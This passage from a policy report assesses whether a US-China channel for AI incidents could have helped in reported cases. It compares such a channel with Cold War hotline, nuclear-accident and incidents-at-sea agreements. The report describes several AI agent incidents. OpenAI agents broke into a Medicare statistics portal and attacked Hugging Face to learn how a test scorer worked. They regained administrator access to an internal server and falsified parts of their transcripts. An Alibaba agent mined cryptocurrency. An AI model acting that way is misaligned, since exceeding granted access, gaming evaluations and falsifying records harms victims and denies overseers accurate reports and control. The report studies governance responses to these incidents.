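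OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. (Many reports give the UTC date, 18 June.) The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had seen individual Medicare details.

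Nobody noticed the portal incident at the time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier test and training runs, and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company then waited about four weeks to tell Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

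OpenAI emailed the warning at 2.42 am on 10 September. Albanese complained that it had gone to a public mailbox, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The mailbox was public, but Services Australia uses it for cybersecurity tip-offs rather than general enquiries, so an independent researcher who had found a flaw in the portal would have written to the same address. OpenAI's email also resembled a tip-off because it described a "security vulnerability", but it went on to explain that one of OpenAI's models had already used the flaw to read files on the server.

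Services Australia treated it as a tip-off too. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email on Friday afternoon, 35.5 hours after it was sent. On Monday they began testing whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September and that day told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but Services Australia first asked it for details on 22 September, according to a Guardian report cited by Bot Mutiny. Albanese announced the breach from New York on 23 September, when it was already 24 September in Australia.

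### How long each stage took

The table gives the delays in both cases, using Australian time for the Australian case. OpenAI's records show only that the company knew by 12 August, so the first Australian figure is a maximum and the second a minimum.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| From first access until OpenAI knew of the victim | 9 days | up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI told the victim | less than a day | at least 29 days |
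| From the warning until the victim's staff read it | same day | 35.5 hours |
| From the warning until the national cyber agency knew | not reported | 5 days |
| From the warning until the head of government's office knew | not reported | 9 days |
| From the warning until the public knew of OpenAI's role | 1 day | 14 days |

Hugging Face waited nine days to learn who had attacked it, and OpenAI itself did not know for almost all of that time. Services Australia waited 83 days, at least 29 of them after OpenAI knew. A duty to warn could most easily have shortened those 29 days.

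The wait was a practical problem even though the agent had long since stopped. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the agent used it, which suggests that anyone else who found it could have exploited it throughout that time.

### The thin record from China

No Chinese developer has published anything comparable. The nearest case is a training incident involving ROME, an agent built at the technology company Alibaba. The developers reported that the agent used training hardware to mine cryptocurrency without being asked to, and that a firewall at Alibaba's cloud business raised the first alarm. The public record consists mainly of a short passage in a technical report, with no dated timeline and no indication of whether anyone informed a regulator, so any delay cannot be calculated.

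The thin record is weak evidence of how often Chinese agents misbehave. Hugging Face published its account before it knew who the attacker was, and the Australian emails came out because a senator asked for them. An incident that stays inside one company's data centre, in China or anywhere else, has no outside victim to publicise it. But the lack of cases gives American officials no basis for estimating how quickly a warning would travel from a Chinese laboratory to Beijing, and from there to Washington.

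### Which steps failed

Detection failed most completely in Australia, where both OpenAI and the government missed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the official investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not caught it. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's alarms did go off, but its staff misjudged what they had found. On 27 June the responders knew about the test, the network activity and the message board, and let the test continue.

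That was a failure to judge the case against a threshold, and OpenAI does not seem to have had a clear one for misbehaving agents. It says it is now developing severity-based triggers that define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. It also expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing how the incident unfolded.

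The warning to Hugging Face worked well. By the time OpenAI understood what had happened, its responders were already talking to Hugging Face's, and both could check the same credentials. The warning in Australia failed because OpenAI chose a slow route and an unhelpful description, and because Services Australia took days to pass the message upwards. An office staffed at all hours would have helped, since Services Australia read the email on a Friday afternoon and began validating the flaw on Monday. Hugging Face may also have lost time to a weekend, since after the attack it changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

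Even a capable victim struggled to establish the cause. Hugging Face recognised an autonomous agent from its behaviour, but could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. The commercial models its investigators first tried had safeguards that blocked them from analysing the attack logs, because requests full of attack code look much the same from a defender as from a hacker. The investigators finished the work by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own computers.

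The victim's evidence also gave an incomplete picture of the motive. Hugging Face, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), concluded that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to the test. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, but it would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether an intrusion was espionage. Only the developer holds the records that could settle the question.

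Even those records need checking, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, substituting a different command for the one they had run. All the cases it saw were small. But if one government offers logs to another as proof that an agent acted without orders, the other can reasonably ask whether the agent altered them.

OpenAI started ending the test runs within hours of the alert on 19 July and blocked the test entirely the next day, but containment took longer to complete. It reported that it had shut down all workloads involving that family of research models by 23 July, then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July. Also on 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material left behind by the earlier attackers and used it to regain administrator access to an internal server. Stopping the original agents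 had not removed that material. In the Australian case, there was no run left to stop, but Services Australia still had to repair the flaw.

Neither case tested whether governments could prevent military escalation. One victim was a private company and the other belonged to a close ally of the United States, so no armed forces had reason to suspect an attack by a rival state.

The review afterwards was the strongest part of the Hugging Face response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 37 pages and the outside investigators published 91 on the same day. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and its team spent six days on the company's premises. But OpenAI set the period under review, and METR did not examine the company's own investigation or check the claims in OpenAI's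 report. The account of who inside OpenAI knew what in May, June and July therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements. In Australia, the tabled documents provide a similar account of the government's side, and it reflects poorly on the government.

### What a government channel could have changed

Even if Hugging Face had been a Chinese platform and the incident channel had already been running by then, Washington could not have warned Beijing between 11 and 20 July, because OpenAI did not know it had a victim. An agreed deadline of an hour or a day would have made no difference, since the deadline period would not have begun.

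Beijing could still have used the channel to ask Washington whose agent was responsible. By 16 July the victim had a detailed record of the attack but did not know whose agent had carried it out, while OpenAI had matching traces on its own servers. If Beijing had passed part of the victim's record to Washington, and Washington had asked the main American developers to search their logs, the match might have come sooner. This could have saved at most four days, counting from the victim's disclosure, and the attack had ended three days before that. The main benefit would therefore have been a shorter period of suspicion. That is a modest gain for a platform that hosts datasets, but if the agents had broken into a power company, a government would have been deciding how to respond during those days.

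For this to work, a procedure would have to cover requests for information as well as warnings, and the victim would have to hand over evidence. Hugging Face was glad that its attack data, including the credentials in it, could stay on its own systems during the analysis. A Chinese operator would probably be even more reluctant to send such material to the US government. The two sides could exchange a short list of identifying traces instead of full logs. The match on 20 July relied on a few such traces: two credentials, a server name and an outside account that both companies had seen.

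A warning before the attack is harder to imagine. On 5 July OpenAI had good evidence that its agents had seized an internal server, but it did not know of any outside victim, so a notification threshold based on damage abroad would not have been met. A threshold based on behaviour might have been, but then Washington would have had to tell Beijing that an unreleased American research model was defeating its developer's controls. That is a lot to ask of a government whose companies are competing with Chinese ones. Requiring the developer to report to its own government is more realistic at that stage, and depends on domestic reporting laws.

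A channel seems more likely to have helped in the Australian case, because OpenAI knew about the intrusion for weeks. If OpenAI had informed the US government in mid-August, and an American office had called a named counterpart in Canberra, Australia could have started its repairs about a month earlier. The counterpart could also have briefed the prime minister that day.

But Washington and Canberra are allies with long-standing cyber and intelligence ties, so officials had plenty of people to call. OpenAI also had its own access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to the Guardian report in Bot Mutiny. Nobody used these routes, because the company had decided to finish its investigation first. A channel between governments can only pass on what a company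 has told officials, so it would not have changed that decision. It also could not have shortened the first 54 days.

### How far these cases fall short of an unstoppable system

Neither case meets the strict standard of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Hugging Face attack fits the European code's less strict standard fairly well, since OpenAI could not reliably direct those agents for several days. The broad Senate definition would cover both cases.

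OpenAI could recover mainly because the models were running on computers it controlled. The agents placed programs on Hugging Face's machines and used other outside services, but those programs waited for instructions from agents inside OpenAI's test environment, so ending the runs cut off the instructions. Recovery was also easier because the agents had carried out the attack to pass a test. The portal case was smaller. It involved a single agent on a research task, and OpenAI found no lasting access left behind.

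Still, nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening. METR found that activity faded after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but its investigators could not explain why so many ended at once. The runs might have lasted longer under different test settings. The agents had also cooperated on a large scale, stolen credentials and falsified their own records, all of which would make a less contained system hard to stop. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a "major warning shot" and says it might be the last. The second claim is harder to support, because the portal breach came to light just weeks later and gave governments another warning.

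OpenAI needed nine days after its first containment measures to find and shut down every running version of one model family, on its own equipment, with help from outside experts and no legal obstacles. That search may be the best guide to a harder case, in which some versions are running on rented servers in China. OpenAI would then also have needed help from companies and officials there, who in July had no agreed procedure for giving it.

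## The Moscow-Washington hotline and the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement

Between 1963 and 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union developed much of what the US-China incident channel still lacks. In 1963 they set up a line for urgent messages, in 1971 they agreed on which events each side had to report, and in 1987 they agreed to open offices for routine notices. Less than three weeks after the Geneva talks, Ruhl (2024) proposed the 1963 and 1971 agreements as models for handling AI incidents in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*.

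### The link of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the leaders of the two nuclear powers depended on messengers, embassy translators and telegraph companies to communicate. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President John F. Kennedy a deal in which Soviet ships would carry no more weapons to Cuba and the United States would promise not to invade (Khrushchev, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). A messenger brought the letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time. According to the heading on another copy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), the State Department passed it to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours after it reached the embassy.

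Two days later, Kennedy told Khrushchev that he was answering a broadcast message because the letter itself had not arrived (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy, 1962). Ruhl recounts that Soviet diplomats in Washington sent their messages by telegraph runner, and that their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled praying that the runner would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

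*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct link to 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, when the Harvard professor Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested it to American officials. Both governments made formal proposals in the first half of 1962, but negotiations stalled until the crisis showed why they needed the link. They signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and the link was running ten weeks later.

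The hotline was a teletype link, not a red telephone. Messages travelled over a 10,000-mile cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* says a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and translated what it received. Simon and Simon explain that the negotiators chose writing because they feared a telephone would encourage hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation. Writing would also suit a warning about an AI system, because account names and server addresses must be exact to be useful.

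The 1963 hotline agreement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963), is only a few sentences long, with a longer annex on machines, codes and costs. The link was "for use in time of emergency", a phrase the negotiators did not define. Each government had to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to send or answer any. According to FAS, Washington had suggested before the signing that the link be reserved for cases such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, but the two sides did not make this a rule.

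The hotline was only a channel for communication and did not oblige either government to warn the other or to act. Its practical arrangements were still much more detailed than anything Washington and Beijing had published by late November 2026. The annex required each government to name the agency responsible for the link and specified the equipment, including a year's supply of spare parts.

### First serious use, June 1967

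The hotline carried its first substantive message on the morning of 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Soviet Premier Aleksey Kosygin's message reached Washington just before 8 a.m., and President Lyndon Johnson answered at 8:57, according to the archive's note to *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (Kosygin, 1967). By 10 June the two sides had exchanged 20 messages.

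The hotline made transmission fast, but that does little to help when governments are slow to send their messages. The U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times for two messages sent on the evening of 6 June, which took three and five minutes to arrive. But 38 minutes passed between Johnson's approval of his message and its transmission. On the Soviet side, Simon and Simon found that another message went out ten hours after the leadership had settled its contents.

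The agreement's lack of a rule on when to write also meant that neither side had grounds to complain if the other stayed silent. Between 12 May and 4 June, while Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran and war drew closer, neither leader used the hotline. It's hard to know how much difference a message would have made, because Moscow was also turning down negotiations through ordinary channels.

Some of the messages were useful and others were alarming. On 8 June, after an attack on the USS *Liberty*, an American ship in the Mediterranean, Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin about the attack before Kosygin had heard of it from anyone else. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson that he had done so. Simon and Simon count this among the hotline's best uses, and it is the closest parallel to an incident warning in the exchange.

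A second episode bears on whether a warning will be believed. Egypt had accused American aircraft of joining the fighting, and Soviet media repeated the charge. Johnson replied that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean confirmed Johnson's account when Moscow asked them, and the Soviet press dropped the charge. Moscow could check the claim with its own ships, but Beijing would have no comparable way to check a message saying that an AI agent on its networks had acted without orders.

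Two days after the *Liberty* messages, Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Six messages followed in little more than three hours. The Americans made no threats in return, told Moscow that Israel had accepted a ceasefire, and asked the Soviets to use their influence with Syria, where Washington no longer had an embassy. Kosygin did so, which made this joint action of a kind, though the two leaders improvised it under pressure. Meanwhile, a Soviet intelligence officer had arranged to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react to an intervention, but by the time they met, the hotline exchange had already moved on. Simon and Simon conclude that speed can deprive leaders of information they would have got from slower contacts, and that a hotline is a poor place to negotiate.

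US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger took a more favorable view in 1983, calling the link "invaluable in major crises", according to the security-policy magazine War on the Rocks. Outsiders can't easily check this because scholars have ready access only to the 1967 messages. The link outlasted the Soviet Union, and President Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against hacking the US election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

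### The 1971 agreement, article by article

On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union supplemented the hotline with a duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the agreement grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where one working group studied how to exchange information after a nuclear incident and another studied how to improve the hotline.

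Article 1 of the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement requires each side to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons, but gives neither side a say in how the other does this.

Article 2 contains the main duty: the governments must notify each other "immediately" of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty depends on the incident's possible consequences and is hardly restricted by its cause. A technician's mistake, an officer acting without orders and an event nobody can explain would all qualify if they met those two conditions. Each government has to judge the risk of war for itself.

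Article 2 also requires the government whose weapon is involved to immediately make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it does damage. The article does not oblige the other government to help, nor does it give that government a right to watch.

Article 3 requires each government to notify the other at once if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, again provided there could be a risk of nuclear war. A government that suspects its rival of jamming its radar would therefore have to tell that rival. It is striking that two enemies agreed to this, because such a message reveals something about what the sender's sensors can detect.

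Article 4 requires each side to give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each side to act in a way that makes its behaviour harder to misread, and allows it to send or request information. Article 6 makes the hotline the main route for urgent messages, which gave the 1963 link a defined purpose. Article 7 provides for consultations and possible amendments. Under Articles 8 and 9, the agreement has no end date and took effect on signature.

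The 1971 agreement has no inspections or penalties, and a government that hid an accident might never be found out. Its strength is that a country that has lost control of a nuclear weapon has a strong incentive to tell its rival that nobody ordered a launch. The Lima understanding has no comparable duty to warn.

### The offices of 1987

Under a further agreement, signed on 15 September 1987, each government opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its capital. The American center is in the State Department, and the Russian one is now in the defence ministry. According to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1987), the centers started work on 1 April 1988, connected by direct satellite links that could carry full texts and graphics. Operators could also type to each other to sort out problems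 before sending a message.

The centers turned an occasional exchange between leaders into a job for permanent staff. Each government decides how many people it needs but must keep its center functioning, and representatives of the two centers meet at least once a year. The sides also had to agree on the scope and format of the notices, so that officers would not have to write them from scratch or guess what the other side wanted to know. Communications are confidential unless both sides decide otherwise. Either government can withdraw with 12 months' written notice. The AI channel has no similar notice requirement to protect it if the trade truce collapses.

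The original list of notices covered only missile launches, under Article 4 of the 1971 agreement and a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Later arms control treaties added inspections and major exercises, among other things, which gave the staff regular messages to handle. Accident warnings under Article 2 were not on the list, and the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance notes that nobody intended the centers to manage crises. The hotline remained the main route for urgent news.

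The division between the hotline and the 1987 centers would suit AI less well. A president can understand a warning that a missile has gone astray, but whoever first reads a warning about a runaway AI agent needs to be able to recognise which accounts to block. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes keeping the channel in practice through regular non-emergency exchanges. It also suggests an American office modelled on the nuclear center, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with AI developers. If such an office also handled emergencies, its staff would do the routine work of the 1987 centers and part of the hotline's job.

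### The same provisions for an AI system

The table gives a version of each provision for an AI system outside its owner's control. Most of the AI wording is adapted directly from the nuclear texts. The suggestions on training runs and military systems in the Article 4 row are Ruhl's.

| Nuclear provision | Version for an AI system |
|---|---|
| 1963: a direct link for emergencies | A direct link with technical staff at both ends |
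| Article 1: keep up safeguards | Each government makes sure its developers and armed forces can monitor and stop their AI systems |
| Article 2: warn of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident | Warn when an AI system acts without authorization, or for unknown reasons, and could cause serious harm in the other country or look like an attack |
| Article 2: make the weapon harmless | End the runs, cancel the system's passwords and keys, and delete the copies within reach |
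| Article 3: warn of unidentified objects or interference | Warn of an unidentified agent on sensitive networks, or of tampering with the systems that monitor them |
| Article 4: announce missile launches | Announce tests that could reach foreign networks, major training runs, or new military AI systems |
| Article 5: avoid being misread, and ask questions | Explain drastic containment measures, and ask whether the other side recognises an agent |
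| Article 6: use the hotline for urgent messages | Decide in advance which line carries an AI warning |
| Article 7: consult and amend | Revise the threshold as AI systems change |
| 1987: staffed offices, agreed formats, regular meetings | A point of contact, a standard warning form and frequent practice |

Article 3 would probably adapt best to AI. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instead broken into a sensitive Chinese network, a similar rule would have required Beijing to report them to Washington even before it knew who had sent them. An AI version of Article 5 would cover requests for help in identifying them.

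The 1971 agreement's threshold for warnings would work badly for AI. Article 2 requires a warning only if an incident could create a risk of nuclear war, and neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Australian breach came close to that. An AI agreement with the same condition would have required no warning in either case. A threshold of "serious harm" would cover more incidents, but it would also give officials more room to argue over which ones qualify. American and Chinese officials don't yet have a shared idea of the AI disaster they are trying to prevent, as the 1971 negotiators did for nuclear weapons.

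It would also be hard to get agreement on announcing training runs. A missile launch toward another country is visible once it happens, so announcing it reveals little. A large training run can stay private, and a competitor could learn something about a company's next product from its timing. It would make more sense to start by announcing tests that might affect foreign networks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

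Article 2 of the 1971 agreement places the duty to make a nuclear weapon harmless on the state it belongs to, and each government could be expected to know which weapons were its own. An AI system, by contrast, might use a model whose parameters a Chinese developer has published, run on servers in California and take its instructions from a customer in Brazil. Neither the developer nor the Chinese government could shut that copy down. A workable version of Article 2 would probably have to place the duty on the government with authority over the computers, whoever built the model, but that government may first learn of the system from the warning.

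A related difficulty is that a model can be in many places at once. Engineers can end the danger from a damaged bomb by disarming it, but deleting one copy of a model leaves the others intact. OpenAI took nine days to finish shutting down one model family even on its own equipment. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes that the channel cover, among other cases, the theft of a frontier model's parameters followed by their uncontrolled spread across global networks. After such a spread, nobody could honestly report that the system had been made harmless.

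The nuclear agreement also relies on a chain of command. A soldier who finds something wrong with a warhead reports to an officer, and the report reaches a government that already has a duty to act on it. A developer's engineer reports to a manager, who may want to consult lawyers or finish an investigation before calling anyone, as OpenAI did in the Australian case. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* concedes that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, and that knowing too little about incidents at home could cause confusion between them. It recommends setting up the channel anyway, because mature reporting systems may take too long to develop. That seems right for the channel, but a binding duty to warn is harder to justify while governments cannot be sure they will hear about the incidents they have promised to report.

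In the Hugging Face case, the developer learned of the attack too late for a hotline to help. Ruhl instead imagines China learning that an advanced civilian AI system from a third country is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might then have only minutes to act together. In 1967, Johnson took about an hour to answer Kosygin, with his advisers gathered in the Situation Room. If Ruhl's scenario is realistic, officials would need authority to take some first steps before their leaders had spoken, and none of the three nuclear agreements gives them that authority.

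Some of the differences make the AI case easier. A nuclear detonation can't be undone, so a late warning does little to prevent the damage. A late warning about an AI agent can still help the victim close the security hole it used, change stolen passwords or search for other copies. Governments can also practise with real but minor AI incidents, which they are unlikely to want to do with nuclear weapons.

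### Warning without settling blame

The 1971 agreement suggests a good way to handle incidents in which nobody may be able to quickly tell a runaway AI agent from an attack. It covers "any other unexplained incident" as well as accidents and unauthorized acts, and Article 3 extends to unidentified objects, so the recipient of a warning does not have to accept any account of who was responsible. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes the same approach, limiting messages to technical facts and keeping disputes over attribution off the channel.

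This would not stop a government from ordering an attack and then reporting it as unexplained. But the recipient loses nothing by reading such a message, since it can keep defending its networks and investigating. A false report would also carry some risk for the sender, because its technical details might later contradict the sender's account.

The 1971 agreement's duty to warn is much easier to apply to an AI agent that neither government recognises than its duty to act. The two governments can still warn each other about the agent, but the agreement makes the government that owns a weapon responsible for stopping it. To stop such an agent, they would have to start with the computers it is running on and work out who has the authority to disconnect them.

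## Incidents at sea and the US-China military channels

Rival warships and aircraft meet far more often than accidents with nuclear weapons occur, and a crew may have only minutes to work out what the other side intends. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for such meetings in 1972. Since 1998 the United States and China have developed similar arrangements, but these have been less reliable. Both sets of rules matter for loss of control because a foreign crew may well be the first to notice a military drone acting without authorization.

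### Rules, signals and complaints between navies

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships deliberately bumped each other, and pilots practised attacks on the other side's vessels. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making another close pass of the carrier USS *Essex*, killing everyone on board, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to practical discussions held away from political publicity.

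The Incidents at Sea agreement, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, sets rules for how commanders behave near the other side's forces. Under its main provisions, as listed in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), ships must keep well clear of each other and must not disrupt the other side's formations. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, or shine lights onto the other ship's bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. The agreement sets no minimum distance, but it assigned a committee to study whether fixed distances would work. According to a U.S. Navy fleet instruction, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), it covers submarines only when they are surfaced.

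The two navies adopted a special code in 1974 to make their intentions clear. A captain can use flags, a flashing light or the radio to signal, for example, that his ship cannot turn to port. The other captain answers with ZL1 if he has understood the signal and ZL3 if he has received it but not understood it. The officers can use the code without sharing a language or calling their capitals first.

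Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals. The U.S. Navy instruction states that these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests" and that officers should not call them that. Under the instruction, crews should provide a chronology, a reconstruction of the ships' tracks and, ideally, video. A crew that accuses the other side of aiming a gun needs footage showing both the weapon's movement and that of the ship filming it.

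The two navies go through the files at a yearly review. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that before the first review, in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation to take no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. The meetings were confidential, and the US Navy had a rubber stamp for papers that only Americans and Soviets were meant to see. An essay from the U.S. Naval Institute cites an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s and heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and would be punished. An admiral would find it much harder to admit this if video of the incident had already been shown on television.

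### Did encounters become safer?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them, and he partly credits the agreement for this. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

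Those figures can't show how much of the decline the agreement caused. Relations between the two governments were improving in 1972 anyway, and navies worried enough to negotiate might have restrained their captains without a treaty. Pedrozo also takes the figures of 100 and 40 from another author. The counts may be incomplete. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), a message to the fleet, says that crews were underreporting incidents with Russia and that this weakened the American position at the yearly review. It doesn't say whether crews also underreported incidents in the 1970s.

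The responses to specific complaints are better evidence. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped" (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Later that year, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet navy harassed American and Japanese ships working on the recovery. The American admiral in charge of the Pacific Fleet recalled that the harassment stopped after Washington complained through the agreed procedure. This testimony comes mostly from Americans who took part, and their accounts are hard to check because of the confidentiality that made the reviews useful.

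The reviews also continued through very bad years in US-Soviet relations. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules six times in eight days around a single ship, the USS *Harlan County*. Senior officers considered postponing the May review. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon lawyer, argued that a postponement would let the Soviets call the agreement breached and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual entertainment. When the Soviets visited the United States in 1981, they saw the Smithsonian and a home-and-garden store in the Virginia suburbs, after touring New York on their 1979 visit.

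Russia and the United States still held the review after regular contact between their navies stopped over the annexation of Crimea, according to Copp's *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016). They met again in Moscow in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). The Soviet side seems to have valued the arrangement partly for prestige, since it gave the Soviet navy a direct relationship with the U.S. Navy that no other Soviet service had. Eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

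### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 1998 and 2014

The US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 adopted the yearly consultations and their confidentiality, but contained no detailed rules of conduct or signals. The two militaries could therefore discuss a dangerous encounter, but had no agreed standard for judging who had behaved badly. American negotiators kept "incidents at sea" out of the title because they thought the phrase suggested a cold war.

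In 2000 a working group of Pacific navies introduced the Code for Unalerted Encounters at Sea, which gave ships a common set of signals and was based on the idea behind the US-Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement. In April 2014 representatives of 21 navies meeting in Qingdao reaffirmed that they would use the code.

Two bilateral memoranda followed that November. The first arranged for the two sides to notify each other voluntarily of major military activities, including new defence policies and exercises. In 2015 they added provisions to it for using their defence telephone link in a military crisis. The second covered encounters at sea and in the air. It reaffirmed the international rules both countries already accepted, defined terms and set out how ships should behave near each other, including a ban on simulated attacks similar to the 1972 ban. An annex on encounters between aircraft followed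 ten months later.

By late 2015, Washington and Beijing had most of the procedures for incidents at sea that Washington and Moscow had. Defence officials had signed them in several documents, rather than in one agreement between the two governments. Close encounters still continued. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* lists several between 2001 and 2018, the last a near-collision between a Chinese warship and the American destroyer *Decatur*.

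### Hainan, Taiwan and the balloon

The 1998 agreement faced its first severe test on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The damaged American plane landed at a military airfield on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September, in Guam, after China had returned the aircraft in pieces. The meeting helped the two sides review the accident, but they had to handle the emergency itself through ordinary diplomacy.

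In August 2022 Beijing cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. None of these talks was related to her visit. The maritime meetings were meant to make encounters between the two militaries safer, and Beijing stopped them when encounters around Taiwan were becoming more likely.

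Six months later a large Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. Washington said it was spying. After an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Although a telephone link had been in place for years, China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

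The meetings resumed after Xi promised Biden in November 2023 to reopen military contacts. Senior officers spoke by video that December, and the maritime safety talks returned in April 2024. But in July 2024 Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. It was still willing to break off talks about one danger because of a dispute over something else.

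The maritime talks continued under Trump, with meetings in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which suggests that neither thought the existing arrangements were enough. Neither has said publicly whether an officer who calls in a crisis can now expect an answer.

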